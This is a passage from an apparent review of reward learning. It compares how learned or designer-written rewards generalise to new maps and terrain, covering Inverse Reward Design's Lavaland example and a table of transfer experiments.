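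The new method's average success rate was 81.2% over nine tasks, including a maze, block stacking and opening drawers. The best competing method for each task averaged 24.7 percentage points less. Some of the differences on individual tasks are uncertain. For example, the new method succeeded at locking a door 57.6% of the time, give or take 31.8 points, compared with 52.0% for the best competing method.

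However, the agent learned the reward and the policy together while practising the same task used for the test. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that the reward "cannot be reused to train a new policy from scratch". Their results show that data from related tasks can replace many demonstrations, but their experiments don't test reward transfer. The experiments also don't properly test new object types. Some scenes contained distracting objects of various shapes, but the agent received measurements of positions, not shapes or images.

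### Terrain the designer never considered

If a feature never appears in training, the learner can at best treat its weight as uncertain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to act on that uncertainty. The method starts from a linear reward written by a designer rather than from demonstrations. Because the designer has only certain environments in mind, the method treats the written weights w as evidence about the true weights θ.

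It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(w | θ) ∝ exp( β θ·μ(w) )

Here μ(w) contains the feature expectations that an optimal policy for the written weights produces in the training environment. If that environment has no gravel, the gravel entry of μ(w) is zero whatever weights the designer writes. The written weights then provide no evidence about the true weight on gravel, so the agent remains as uncertain about it as before.

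Suppose a designer gives road a weight of −1 per cell and leaves gravel at 0. In a new town, a car can cross 9 cells of road or 4 cells of gravel. A planner that uses these weights as given chooses the gravel, because its total reward is 0 and the road's is −9. A cautious planner considers several possible weights and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward. If the weight on gravel could be 1, −1 or −5, the gravel route's worst-case reward is −20, so the cautious planner chooses the road.

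Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland, where the training map contained no lava but the new map did. An agent that followed the written reward exactly walked through lava when that route was shorter. The cautious agent usually went around it.

This caution also makes the agent avoid harmless novelties. If gravel is good to drive on, the car takes a longer route unnecessarily. If every route contains gravel, knowing that it is unfamiliar doesn't help much in choosing between them. The agent also has to recognise the new terrain as new. An image classifier trained to label everything as road or grass may label gravel as road, and the planner will then treat it as road.

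Like a written reward, a formula doesn't restrict terrain it doesn't mention, so "never touch the railway line" permits gravel. A person could add "never enter unfamiliar terrain", but that again requires a reliable label for unfamiliar terrain.

### The combination that remains untested

The table classifies these experiments by what changed between training and testing.

| Experiment | What changed | Task specification | Reward | Expert data from the new setting |
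|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, grid | Starting points | Formula | Linear | None |
| Djeumou and colleagues, robot | Starting points | Formula | Linear | None |
| Lennon, Camp Lejeune | Possibly the region of the map | Formula | Linear | Unclear |
| Wigness and colleagues, Husky | At least the starting points | None | Linear | Unclear |
| Levine and colleagues, highways | Map | None | Nonlinear | None |
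| Memarian and colleagues, aircraft | Map | Learned automaton | Neural | None |
| Wang, MiniGrid | Map | Learned automaton | Neural | None |
| Szot and colleagues | Starting points and goals | None | Neural | None |
| Gui and Doshi | Dynamics, and the goal in one test | None, but a goal bonus in one test | Neural | None in the main tests |
| Gui and colleagues | Pairing of dynamics and goal | Stage labels only | Neural | 20% of one run |
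| Liu and Zhang | Starting points and layout | None | Neural | 2 to 25 runs |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Lavaland | Unseen terrain | None | Linear, written by a person | None |

None of these experiments clearly tests a linear reward that was learned with a written formula in one environment and then used, with its weights fixed, to compute a policy on a new map. The trial in Camp Lejeune comes closest, but its result is ambiguous. Such a reward is also untested under new dynamics or with unseen features, and no experiment in the table tests new object types separately from other changes.

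Such a test would also need a baseline planner that uses only the formula, since most formulas in these papers specify the destination and the forbidden areas, which may be enough for success on any map. The new map would have to allow several ways of satisfying the formula, so that the researchers could see whether the agent chose the one the demonstrator would have preferred.
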